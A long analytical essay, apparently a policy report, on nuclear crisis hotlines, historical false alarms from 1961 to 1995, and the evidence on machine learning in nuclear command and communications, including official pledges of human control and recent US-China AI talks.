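Instant translation would have saved at most 22 of the 152 minutes, or about 14%. Johnson and his advisers spent more than half the time deciding what to say, and a faster decision would probably not have been better.

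Accuracy is a better argument for machine translation. The first version of each message was a sight translation, made by a linguist while reading. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, was in the room on 10 June and checked the Russian himself to confirm that it included the words "including military", according to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*. A careful translation could take much longer. Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* lists the sight translation of one of Kosygin's messages on 8 June at 10:28 a.m. and the official translation at 12:35 p.m. Software that produced a second version within seconds could have flagged any disagreement with the sight translation while Johnson was still drafting his reply.

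But the advisers mostly disagreed about things that were not in the text. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Thompson recalled them debating whether the Soviet leaders really intended to send forces or were testing Johnson, and whether a polite answer would look like retreat. They also did not know whether Israel was still advancing, as Kosygin claimed. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, tried to find out through friendly governments that still had diplomats in Damascus. They got the answer from televised UN Security Council proceedings, which showed that Israel had accepted the ceasefire arrangements.

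Johnson's written replies over the hotline were calm and reassuring. He also sent a threat by ordering the US Sixth Fleet to turn towards the eastern Mediterranean, where, as Helms pointed out, Soviet submarines would see it and report to Moscow. Simon and Simon credit the peaceful outcome mainly to level-headed American decisions, and regard Kosygin's ultimatum as a reckless use of the hotline.

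### Good and bad uses of a working link

The best evidence that a hotline can prevent a misperception comes from the same week. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions* records that American officials at first thought the attack was probably Egyptian. They sent aircraft to the scene, which observers on a Soviet ship might have mistaken for the start of an American attack on Egypt. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin what the aircraft were doing, and Kosygin passed the message to Cairo. Thompson thought this had made a big impression on the Soviet leaders.

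Two days earlier, when Soviet newspapers were accusing the United States of joining the Israeli air attacks, Johnson had replied over the hotline with a claim that Moscow could check. He said the Soviet leaders should know better, since "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its own ships in the area, which reported no American involvement, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept arguing against a charge that Moscow had privately dropped.

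The hotline could also quickly deliver a message that contained little information. Everything in Kosygin's first message, on 5 June, could have gone through ordinary diplomats a few hours later. It mentioned fighting only between Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had already joined in. Simon and Simon suspect that the Soviet leadership had drafted it before the war to buy time. They concede that Moscow may simply have been behind with the news, and it is impossible to tell from the archives which explanation is right. A faster hotline would only have delivered a stalling message sooner, though faster reports from Cairo and Damascus might have made an honest one more useful.

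A message can be misunderstood even when every word is correct. American operators asked their Moscow counterparts how to address the premier, and put the answer, "Comrade Kosygin", at the top of Johnson's first message. Soviet officials wondered whether the president was mocking them. Anatoly Dobrynin, their ambassador to Washington, was at the Moscow end and guessed what had happened. A good language model might have flagged the phrase as odd from an American president, and modest help of this kind seems realistic.

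For more than three weeks before the war, as Egypt closed a vital strait to Israeli ships and both sides mobilised, neither superpower used the hotline, though no technical fault prevented it. Simon and Simon see the Soviet silence as part of a generally uncooperative policy, but Johnson did not use the hotline either. Both governments used other channels, with little result.

The slow link in 1967 ran from Moscow to the Soviet mission at the UN in New York. On 6 June Johnson offered to support a ceasefire with withdrawal behind the old armistice lines, which the Soviet side wanted. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. In the meantime the Soviet ambassador at the UN agreed to a ceasefire without withdrawal, which Washington was happy to accept. Thompson said that the United States would probably have accepted the earlier version, and that "the Russians suffered from a communications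 problem."

Simon and Simon report, however, that the ambassador's new orders told him to seek withdrawal but allowed a simple ceasefire as a fallback, so he was not acting without permission. They add that Moscow was in such a hurry to reach him that a deputy foreign minister phoned New York on an open line to say the orders were coming. Still, a fast and secure internal channel might have won the Soviet Union better terms, but no one can say the same of a faster hotline that week.

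The next Arab-Israeli war, in October 1973, followed a similar pattern. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet leader, Brezhnev, used the hotline to protest against Israeli violations of a ceasefire. His message reached Washington at 12:36 p.m. on 23 October, and Nixon replied at 1:10 p.m., according to a note accompanying *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973). The next night, a letter sent through the Soviet embassy warned that the Soviet Union might send troops on its own. American officials met without Nixon and raised the alert level of US forces worldwide, including nuclear forces.

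For years Americans saw the Soviet conduct as an attempt to undermine American influence in the region. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* summarises an article that argues from newer evidence that it was simply bad crisis management. If so, American officials received the letter intact but misread its motive. Better translation would have changed little, since the threat of unilateral action was clear in English.

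Leaders have also used the hotline to apply pressure. Miller cites Henry Kissinger, who recalled sending a hotline message to Moscow during the 1971 India-Pakistan war "to keep up the pressure". Miller also cites President Jimmy Carter, who said he used the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan to send the toughest message of his presidency.

Engineers have meanwhile made the link better at carrying messages. Satellite circuits were added in 1978, and by 1986 facsimile machines let the two sides send maps and charts. Email followed in 2008. These upgrades mainly protect messages against loss and delay. It is hard to find a crisis in the public record that went better because of one of them.

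### False alarms

As far as the public record shows, officers in the best-known false alarms of nuclear attack learned from their own side's equipment, or from the people operating it, that no attack was under way. Leaders did not resolve any of these alarms by asking the other side.

The earliest of these scares came in 1961, a year of tension over Berlin, when the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and missiles, lost contact with NORAD, the command responsible for warning of an attack. *To the Point of Failure* (Walker and Wehsener, 2022) reports that the failure also cut the headquarters off from three early-warning radars, and that officers there wondered if they were under attack. Supposedly separate lines all ran through one relay station, where a motor had overheated. The officers ruled out an attack after a bomber crew flying near the radar at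 Thule, in Greenland, reported that the base was still there. Software that reroutes messages could not have helped because every route went through the same building, but a second relay station in a different building would have.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites and found no sign of a missile. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Brezhnev later sent Carter a message expressing concern about the false alarm.

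The following June, the displays showed attacks again, but the number of missiles kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors showed nothing, and officers concluded that the alarm was false. Engineers eventually traced it to a faulty chip. NORAD tested its communication lines by continually sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

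Both alarms were cases of altered information, and preventing them did not require machine learning. Keeping exercise data off the live system would have stopped the first. An error-detecting code, a few extra digits that the receiver recalculates from the rest of the message, would probably have caught the second. Officers identified both alarms as false by checking sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. A modern system that fuses all of its data early, with or without a learned model, could make that check impossible unless its designers deliberately preserve it.

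On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the warning centre near Moscow, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radars later confirmed that no missiles were coming. The alarm was apparently triggered by sunlight reflected from high clouds, which lined up with the satellite's view in a way the designers had not allowed for.

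A machine-learning model could easily have made the same mistake if it had never seen this rare alignment in training. Distinguishing a missile's exhaust from a bright cloud is a matter of recognising patterns, which may suit machine learning, but the system had only recently entered service, so engineers would have had few examples of the alignment to train on. Petrov's argument about the number of missiles came from his idea of how a war would start, not from the satellite data, and a denial from Washington would have given him little information.

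In the last case, on 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway's northern coast to study the aurora. It resembled a missile from an American submarine on Russian radar, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and the briefcase he would use to authorise a nuclear launch. Norway had told Russia about the rocket weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. They tracked the rocket for some minutes until it was clear that it was not heading for Russia. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin was ever close to ordering a nuclear launch, and the Russian records that might settle the matter are closed.

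This is the false alarm that better communication would most obviously have prevented, and the communication needed was internal. Simple software that stored foreign launch notices and compared them with new radar tracks would have been enough. A language model could help by extracting the date, place and direction from a diplomatic letter that follows no standard format. A person would need to check its output, because a wrong entry might lead a crew to dismiss a real missile as a research rocket.

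### Routine notices, and the end of New START

By 1995 the United States and Russia already had a system for sending each other such notices. In 1987 they had agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock. The centres handle notices that arms control agreements require and let experts talk without involving a president. Steins recommends their daily exchanges as a model for other countries, because regular use keeps the equipment working and the operators familiar with it. The centres also help prevent misunderstanding, because a government that knows about a test launch in advance doesn't have to work out what it is when it happens.

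New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, produced much of this traffic. Each side had to notify the other of events such as moving a missile or converting a bomber, and together they sent more than 25,000 notices. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending them. The United States began withholding most of its own that June. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, more than two years after both governments had stopped meeting this obligation.

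A 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches, and both governments said in 2023 that they would continue to give it. The agreement does not depend on New START, so the treaty's expiry did not cancel it. There is therefore still some protection against the most dangerous kind of surprise, but both governments have lost the background information that helps an analyst tell routine maintenance from preparation for war.

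The two governments had a working, staffed channel with agreed formats but chose to send less through it. Machine learning could partly compensate by finding the same movements in satellite images, but these findings would be inferences, without confirmation from the government that used to report the movements.

### Recent crises

In 2017, American and Russian officers in Syria used their hotline as often as ten or twelve times a day to avoid collisions, according to press reports that Miller cites. Steins writes that it worked well until Russia began using it to make ambiguous threats. In February 2018, pro-government fighters, many of them Russian mercenaries, attacked a position that American troops shared with their Syrian partners. American aircraft and artillery destroyed much of the attacking force.

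Steins attributes the disaster to the Russian side misreading an American reply. Jim Mattis, the US defense secretary, instead told Congress that Russian commanders had assured the Americans that the attackers were not their people, which would make the failure a false or ill-informed answer rather than a misunderstanding. If the Russian officers on the line did not know what the mercenaries were doing, the missing communication was between two groups of Russians. Clearer sound or better translation seems unlikely to have stopped the attack in either version, although in Steins's, a translation that spelled out "we are staying and will defend this position" might have helped.

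The unanswered American call to China in 2023 is a simpler case because China's defence ministry openly refused it. Walker and Wehsener report the scholar Tong Zhao's explanation that Chinese officials fear an adversary could use such channels to spread disinformation. Steins points to another explanation in a Chinese working paper, which supports better crisis communication only once broader security conditions improve. On that view, China stays silent to put pressure on the United States. Authentication might ease a fear of impostors, but Chinese officials may be just as worried about what the real American government would say.

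Governments can become willing to talk again without any new equipment. In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts, and two years later the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up further military channels. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) discusses an American proposal for an "AI hotline" and urges the two governments to plan how they would talk about an emergency caused by an AI error. The hotline would be for calls about AI, and the proposal includes no role for AI in carrying them.

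The public evidence on the American lines to Russia also concerns whether the two sides are willing to use them. Steins cites a Reuters report from October 2024 in which Russia said its emergency hotlines with the United States and NATO remained in place. A month later, the Kremlin's spokesman said the presidents' line existed but was not in use. In February 2026, on the day New START expired, the US military announced that the two countries would resume high-level military dialogue, which they had broken off before the invasion of Ukraine.

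India and Pakistan had a more encouraging experience. A military hotline connects their two directors of military operations. Walker and Wehsener quote a description of it as "noisy and unreliable" for decades. On 7 May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan after a massacre of tourists in Kashmir, and four days of missile, drone and air attacks followed. By the Indian army's account, its director tried to contact his counterpart after the first strikes to explain them, and Pakistan rebuffed him. The Pakistani director called on the afternoon of 10 May, and a ceasefire was in force within about an hour and a half. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire largely held.

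The hotline between India and Pakistan worked on 10 May because both governments now wanted to stop fighting. American officials had been telephoning both capitals, and the two countries disagree about how much that mattered. Officers on both sides work in English, so a robust line mattered more than machine translation, which they didn't need. If the afternoon's call had failed, diplomats could probably have arranged the ceasefire another way, but the fighting would have continued in the meantime. Both states have nuclear weapons, and their missiles can reach each other's bases in minutes.

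### Broken links and unwilling leaders

Miller describes a hotline as an instrument that states use for whatever purposes they choose, and these cases support his view. Since 1963, no breakdown of the hotline between Washington and Moscow has decided the outcome of a publicly known crisis between them. Most of the trouble with hotlines between rivals has come from states refusing to talk or misreading each other's motives, so the claim that politics has mattered more than broken links is fairly well supported for hotlines.

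More robust communications would have fixed more failures on links inside a single state than on hotlines. The scare of 1961 began with a relay station, and those of 1979 and 1980 began with faulty data on American lines. In 1995, Norway's message reached the receiving government but was not passed on inside it. On 11 September 2001, President Vladimir Putin was worried about the higher alert level of American nuclear forces and tried to call President George W. Bush, but Walker and Wehsener report that the White House could not reach Bush aboard Air Force One. His national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, spoke to Putin instead.

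The public record is probably biased towards political failures. Walker and Wehsener note that many operational failures never become public, because officials don't notice them, quietly fix them or cover them up out of embarrassment. By contrast, a government whose call goes unanswered has a strong incentive to say so. The record also leaves out crises that never developed because somebody sent a routine notice in time. It contains around a dozen cases, most of them American or Soviet, so a few newly opened files could change the balance.

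There is no known case of an impostor on a nuclear hotline, but that is weak evidence of safety, because convincing fakes are recent and a successful one might still be secret. Walker and Wehsener mention Russian pranksters who got calls with several Western politicians by posing as other leaders. Those calls did not go through a dedicated hotline, but a leader who relied on ordinary phones in a crisis would lose whatever protection the hotline gives.

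Historical evidence is thinnest for the conditions in which a learned radio receiver is supposed to be most useful. Nobody has tried to keep a hotline open while an opponent was jamming it or destroying its ground stations, and the Moscow–Washington line built its good record over 60 years in which nobody attacked it. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that the line might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and the strategist Desmond Ball reached much the same conclusion in 1991.

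## Official statements and inventories: where machine learning is used or planned

Governments rarely disclose what software runs in their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, so outsiders rely on public lists of equipment, officials' speeches and diplomatic texts. This evidence is better for plans than for equipment in use, and far better for the United States than for any other country.

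### The 99-system inventory

In 2019 two American writers argued that the United States needed an automated, AI-based system for responding to nuclear attack. In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, Reiner and Wehsener (2019), of the think tank Technology for Global Security, replied that the debate had left out a more practical question: where deep learning might be useful in the existing network.

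One study estimates that about 39% of 99 known NC3 systems are plausible candidates for deep learning. Estimates of the total number of NC3 systems range from 107 to 240. The study began with a list compiled from unclassified sources, followed by interviews with specialists in machine learning and in NC3.

The article's three examples are all communication equipment. The Modified Miniature Receiver Terminal receives low-frequency broadcasts aboard bombers, the Common Submarine Radio Room handles a submarine's messages, and the Fixed Satellite Service links ground stations by satellite. The article suggests that tasks such as signal processing and sending voice and data might benefit. It began as a reply to a proposal for automated retaliation, but its examples are internal channels, where a more accurate link should reduce error most directly.

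"Plausible candidate" means only that experts thought deep learning might help, not that anyone planned to use it. Reiner and Wehsener do not report how many people they interviewed, how much the interviewees agreed, or what would have disqualified a system. Another panel might well have arrived at 25% or 55%.

Their best-known figure, at least 93 candidate systems, holds only if the systems missing from the list resemble those on it. The table shows how much the figure depends on that assumption.

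| Total systems | Candidates if no unlisted system qualifies | If 39% of unlisted systems qualify | If every unlisted system qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 39 | 42 | 47 |
| 240 | 39 | 94 | 180 |

If there are 240 systems, the interviews are consistent with anywhere from 39 to 180 candidates. The missing systems are unlikely to be a random sample, because analysts can only list what somebody has described in public. Ordinary radios probably appear in public documents more often than warning software or coding equipment, and experts might rate the two groups very differently. Reiner and Wehsener note that counts like theirs usually leave out space systems, many of which they consider prime candidates. That omission makes their total too low.

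The low estimate of 107 NC3 systems is hard to believe. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems, so a total of 107 would leave almost none for the Navy, the Army and the Space Force. The estimates may also differ because analysts disagree about what counts as one system.

Reiner and Wehsener raise the problem of errors building up when many learned subsystems pass information to one another, which matters more than the exact number of systems. As an illustration, if each subsystem passed on a message correctly 99% of the time and errors were independent, a chain of ten would deliver about 90% of messages intact and a chain of 40 about 67%. Real networks have parallel routes and checks that would catch many of these errors. Still, 40 learned components working side by side could be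 much safer than ten in a row, and a count of systems would not show this difference.

### What American officials want

In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to adopt new technologies for displaying information and analysing data, but did not mention AI. In its 2025 posture statement to Congress, Strategic Command said it would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". It also said it needed data scientists cleared to work at several levels of secrecy, and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (quoted in Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*).

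Mishra and Reiner take the change since 2018 as a sign that integration is gaining momentum. The way officials talk has certainly changed, but this is weaker evidence that the equipment has, because the "new technologies" of 2018 could have included machine learning under another name, and by 2025 most of the American government was talking about AI. The remark about bridging a gap suggests that much of the nuclear architecture had yet to adopt the technology.

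In November 2024, General Anthony Cotton, who then led Strategic Command, said he wanted AI to help him return with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours when a president asks how to carry out a course of action. He also wanted help with intelligence products and with tracking the status of his own forces. A president facing incoming missiles cannot wait a couple of hours, so Cotton seems to have been describing a slower crisis, in which staff work causes most of the delay. Faster planning would give leaders more time to think, unless they decided sooner.

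The clearest official proposal to use AI for communication itself came from a 2025 panel of Air Force and Space Force officers, reported in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). Major General Ty Neuman, who directed strategic plans at the Air Force command responsible for bombers and land-based missiles, wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. He said that signals would be "going in 100 different directions" and that a human operator would not know which paths an enemy had compromised.

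A program of this kind would score each link for delay and for the risk of jamming or intrusion, then choose the path with the best total score. Engineers have had reliable methods for choosing the path for decades, so machine learning would be more useful for the scoring, for example by learning what traffic on a link looks like when an intruder is present. The benefit for a launch order may be modest, because the order is short and operators already send it by several routes at once. Voice conferences and large files are harder to send that way, so choosing a good route would matter more for them.

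Neuman also insisted on keeping a human in the loop to make sure that the transmitted data was "exactly right", because AI is only as good as its data and the data might be corrupt. This is hard to reconcile with his case for AI routing. If operators cannot tell which paths are compromised, it is unclear what they would check the machine's choice against. Launch crews can check an order against sealed codes whichever path it took. Warning data is harder to check, because codes can prove which radar sent a report but not that the report is accurate.

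Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested two other uses on the same panel. Software could analyze maintenance records to predict which equipment will fail, so that engineers can plan repairs and avoid unexpected interruptions. It could also look for trends in cybersecurity data. Both uses would help prevent the loss of messages without processing their content, and a mistake would usually lead to an unnecessary repair or investigation. These seem the easiest uses to defend, although a program that reported a healthy link as compromised could lead operators to shut down that link in a crisis.

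### Pathfinder and missile warning

The best-documented system in use, NORAD's Pathfinder software, carries information up the chain of command. It combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture. Previously the data sat in separate systems, so nobody at NORAD could see all of it together. Mishra and Reiner say that Pathfinder has let operators assess threats faster, but they give no figures for missed threats or false alarms.

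A command with so many sensors wants such software because even rare false alarms add up. Suppose each of 300 sensors gave a false alarm in one hour out of a thousand, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in any given hour would be about 26%, so roughly six hours a day would include one. Officers could not treat each alarm as a possible attack, but software that checked each detection against nearby sensors could dismiss most of the false ones.

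But a fault in Pathfinder's fusion step could make several sensors appear to agree. Being able to check with the sensor sites directly, as officers did in 1979, matters more than the number of sensors in the system. It is unclear from public descriptions of Pathfinder whether officers could still do so.

In September 2026, according to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for more software of this kind, which would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi also describes a proposal to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. That comparison would give direct evidence about whether the object is a missile. A connection between a radar track and an intelligence report is much less direct evidence, and an analyst who cannot see why the software linked the two will struggle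 to judge how much it should count.

### Is AI already in NC3?

Experts disagree about whether nuclear-armed states use or plan to use AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who used to run the Pentagon's central AI office, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3. The same month, Mishra and Reiner wrote that NC3 already used narrow AI tools for monitoring, detection, translation and maintenance. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study for the US State Department, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues had also concluded that nuclear systems already contained AI, probably in the parts that sort large amounts of data.

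Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Mishra and Reiner count programs with hand-written rules as AI, including those that have long identified missile launches from sensor data. By that definition, AI has been in NC3 since the Cold War. Shanahan distinguishes between direct integration of AI into NC3, for which he sees no evidence, and AI in neighbouring systems, which he considers almost certain.

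Even so, his claim about intentions seems too strong. He quotes Cotton's testimony that Strategic Command will use machine learning to speed up decisions. It is also hard to treat Pathfinder as merely adjacent to NC3 if, as Mishra and Reiner report, it improves the data NORAD uses to detect incoming nuclear weapons. Public evidence indicates that machine learning already helps process warning data in the United States and that officials want more of it, but nobody has publicly identified a machine-learning component in the links that carry launch orders.

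Mishra and Reiner also write that language processing tools "could be and often are" used to analyse communications and assist in crisis communications. This would be important if it referred to hotlines, but they name no government, system or crisis. They then describe software that searches diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension, so they may have been thinking mostly of analysts rather than hotline operators.

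Reiner co-wrote the 2019 inventory, the 2020 C4ISRNET article that repeated its figures, the 2023 study for the State Department and the 2025 primer, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

Shanahan argues, more usefully, that an inventory of NC3 would miss much of the AI that matters. Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency uses a language model to summarise reports on a rival's troop movements, and the summary shapes a briefing for the president. No list of nuclear systems would include the model, and the president might not know the analyst had used it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort and would help a leader see when apparently separate assessments might share a source of error.

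### Russia and China from the outside

Decades before modern machine learning, Russia and the United States both found ways to send launch orders even after an attack. Russia's Perimetr system was built partly for this purpose. If other links had failed, its rockets would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders by radio. The United States had its own Emergency Rocket Communications System but, according to Reiner and Wehsener, never connected it to an automatic trigger for fear of accidents.

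People outside Russia do not know how automatic Perimetr is. In 2019 Reiner and Wehsener described a machine that combined information and presented it to a human, who remained in charge. In 2023 Wehsener and colleagues thought it probably used AI-driven software to recognise a nuclear strike from sensor readings and might be capable of full automation, though people generally stayed in the loop. Reiner and Wehsener worked on both accounts, so the difference reflects how little outsiders can establish.

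Wehsener and colleagues also state that the Russian military uses AI for data analysis, mainly in early warning, but the source they cite is a news story about nuclear torpedo production, which is poor support. They say only that Russia may be interested in using neural networks to make its communication links less vulnerable. This is a reasonable guess, since Russia worries about losing its links and has built many spare ones, but it is not evidence of a programme.

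More published research is available on China. Wehsener and colleagues describe a command network that once depended on radio and has added fibre-optic cable and satellites since the 2000s. Chinese companies have launched satellites with AI chips that process data on board, and military researchers have worked on extracting patterns from satellite images. Wehsener and colleagues expect China to use AI particularly in early warning, because its military has long feared failing to detect a surprise attack.

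However, most of this shows what Chinese engineers can build and what their institutions like to study. The study suggests that a commercial satellite that sorts its own images could one day help with missile warning, but does not show that it has. The study also lists quantum communication, which protects messages from eavesdroppers and does not depend on machine learning, among the technologies that might reach Chinese NC3.

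The same study also examines Britain and France, and a study by Saltini for the European Leadership Network covers the same four countries and the United States. Neither covers India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. This gap is unfortunate because, if Horowitz is right that insecure states are the most tempted to adopt unreliable systems, some of the most likely early users are among the countries researchers have examined least.

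### Pledges of human control

Most official promises about AI and nuclear weapons concern only the decision to launch. The Biden–Xi agreement of 2024 is one of these, and it is not binding.

An older promise covers more, though it does not mention AI. In a 2022 UN working paper, which Shanahan quotes, Britain, France and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. "Informing" would naturally include providing warning data, and "executing" would include transmitting orders. Strategic Command used almost the same words in its 2025 posture statement.

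The State Department tried to spread this wording more widely. It appeared in the original draft of an American declaration on responsible military AI, but Shanahan points out that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Other governments can therefore endorse it without promising anything about nuclear communications.

Even the broader wording may not restrict much. No person can check every bit that comes out of a radio receiver, and receivers have corrected errors automatically for decades. A government could install a neural network in a submarine's receiver and still truthfully say that humans were involved, because the crew would authenticate the order and decide whether to act on it. This seems a sensible reading of the promise, but a government could make the same argument about software that filters missile warnings for an officer who has two minutes to approve the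 result. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI assessments to keep up.

American law is more specific about communication than these pledges, because Congress included the validation of messages in its 2025 policy statement on AI and nuclear safeguards. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

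According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader agreement in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

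No government can easily verify that another is keeping these pledges. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not software. Even inside a command post, an inspector watching an officer approve a recommendation could not tell whether the officer had considered it or merely accepted it. Examining the code would reveal more, but it would also show the inspector how to attack the system. The pledges may still be useful, because officials in each government can cite them when a contractor or a general proposes something they rule out.

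### The American and Chinese talks

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI. The two governments had not held one since May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). The first meeting took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Trade officials do not run nuclear communications, so the setting suggests that NC3 was not the main subject.

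Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two sides agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another round of talks in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though China's one-page statement gave few details. Neither government has announced a plan to use AI in carrying messages between them.

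The incident channel could still reduce misperception. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, worries that one government might mistake another's AI malfunction for a deliberate hostile act and have little time to find out the truth. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building something more formal later.

Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, set out a fuller design after the May summit. They argue that existing links are too slow and lack technical experts. The telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, almost a hundred times the flight time of a missile from Russia to the United States. They also doubt that China would pick up. China did not answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or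 after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

Their channel would therefore connect civilian agencies, which they expect to be less exposed to political quarrels than the armed forces. Officials would use it routinely for minor matters to keep the contacts active, and would exchange only factual, technical information about incidents, without arguing about blame. Taking part would be voluntary and would commit neither side to anything else. These choices address the main historical weakness of hotlines better than faster equipment would, because they reduce what a government gives up by answering. But a government could still stop replying to show its displeasure, and the proposal can do little to prevent that.

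It is less clear whether anyone would use such a channel for an error in a nuclear warning system. Karson and Koh include malfunctions and unintended effects across borders, but leave clearly hostile incidents between states to other channels. Suppose a learned filter reported a nonexistent missile, and American bomber crews started their engines, as they did in 1980. Chinese satellites might detect the activity. A quick message explaining that a software fault caused the alert could keep Chinese officials from guessing at a more alarming cause, but the United States would have to admit to a rival that its warning system had a weakness. American officials might prefer to say nothing and hope that nobody had noticed.

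The United States and China have not said publicly who will staff the agreed channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Once the channel exists, it will be easier to verify than any pledge of human control, because either side can send a test message and see whether a competent person replies.

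Nuclear diplomacy has proceeded separately and made less progress. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. A three-way dialogue might eventually address the lack of a hotline linking more than two nuclear powers. For now, Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, seems right to expect at most the start of a process, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports.

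### Reviews and confidence-building measures

A government can examine its own systems much more thoroughly than a rival's. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, recommends that every nuclear-armed state carry out fail-safe reviews and include AI in them. These reviews are independent, periodic examinations of whether nuclear and related systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

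Reviewers can't safely assume, as they once could of other systems, that a neural network will behave largely as its designers intended or that engineers can test it adequately, since good results against known kinds of jamming are weak evidence about a new kind. Test results also go out of date when engineers retrain the network. A useful review would therefore have to be repeated with each major update and, as Shanahan's argument implies, trace data from AI tools outside NC3 into the nuclear system.

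Fail-safe reviews cover communications if the reviewers choose to include them, and they could have caught several of the historical faults, such as the single relay station that carried supposedly separate lines in 1961. They do less to reassure rivals, because much of what reviewers found would have to stay secret and another government could only take the results on trust.

Wehsener and colleagues propose four kinds of confidence-building measures for AI, because they expect little from a full arms control treaty. Governments do not yet know what they would be giving up in such a treaty and have been reluctant to restrict a technology that is still developing. Under the proposed measures, states could renounce or limit certain military uses of AI, agree with industry on safety standards, train officials and diplomats to understand the technology, or improve their lines of communication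 with each other.

Their last group explicitly includes making crisis communications more reliable and secure. Better hotlines here are protection against mistakes made by AI elsewhere, which is different from putting AI in the hotline, and the two could conflict. If governments want a hotline to be available when a warning system that uses machine learning has failed, they have good reason to keep similar software out of the hotline, or at least to make sure the line still works with the software switched off.

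Saltini proposes a stricter measure, a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models into NC3 until the nuclear powers agree on how to assess them. For models that pose less risk, officials would discuss how to keep humans in control, and experts would work on the technical details in unofficial talks. This avoids treating all AI alike, but it sorts models partly by type, and the same type of neural network could clean up a radio signal or classify missile launches. A government deciding whether the moratorium applied would need to ask what happens if the network is wrong. The crew's codes would expose an order garbled in the radio receiver, whereas a misclassified launch could go straight into a president's briefing.

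## Engineering experiments: machine learning in radio links and networks

Militaries do not publish test results from nuclear command links, so the public evidence on how well machine learning keeps a link working comes mostly from mobile-phone signals, simulated drones and measurements of the upper atmosphere. The techniques would be much the same in a nuclear link, but the conditions would be harder. A phone network carries billions of messages, gets feedback within milliseconds on whether each one arrived, and rarely faces an enemy. A launch order is a short code that a government may never send and that an opponent may be trying to block, and the submarine crew who receive it cannot safely reply.

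### Avoiding a jammer

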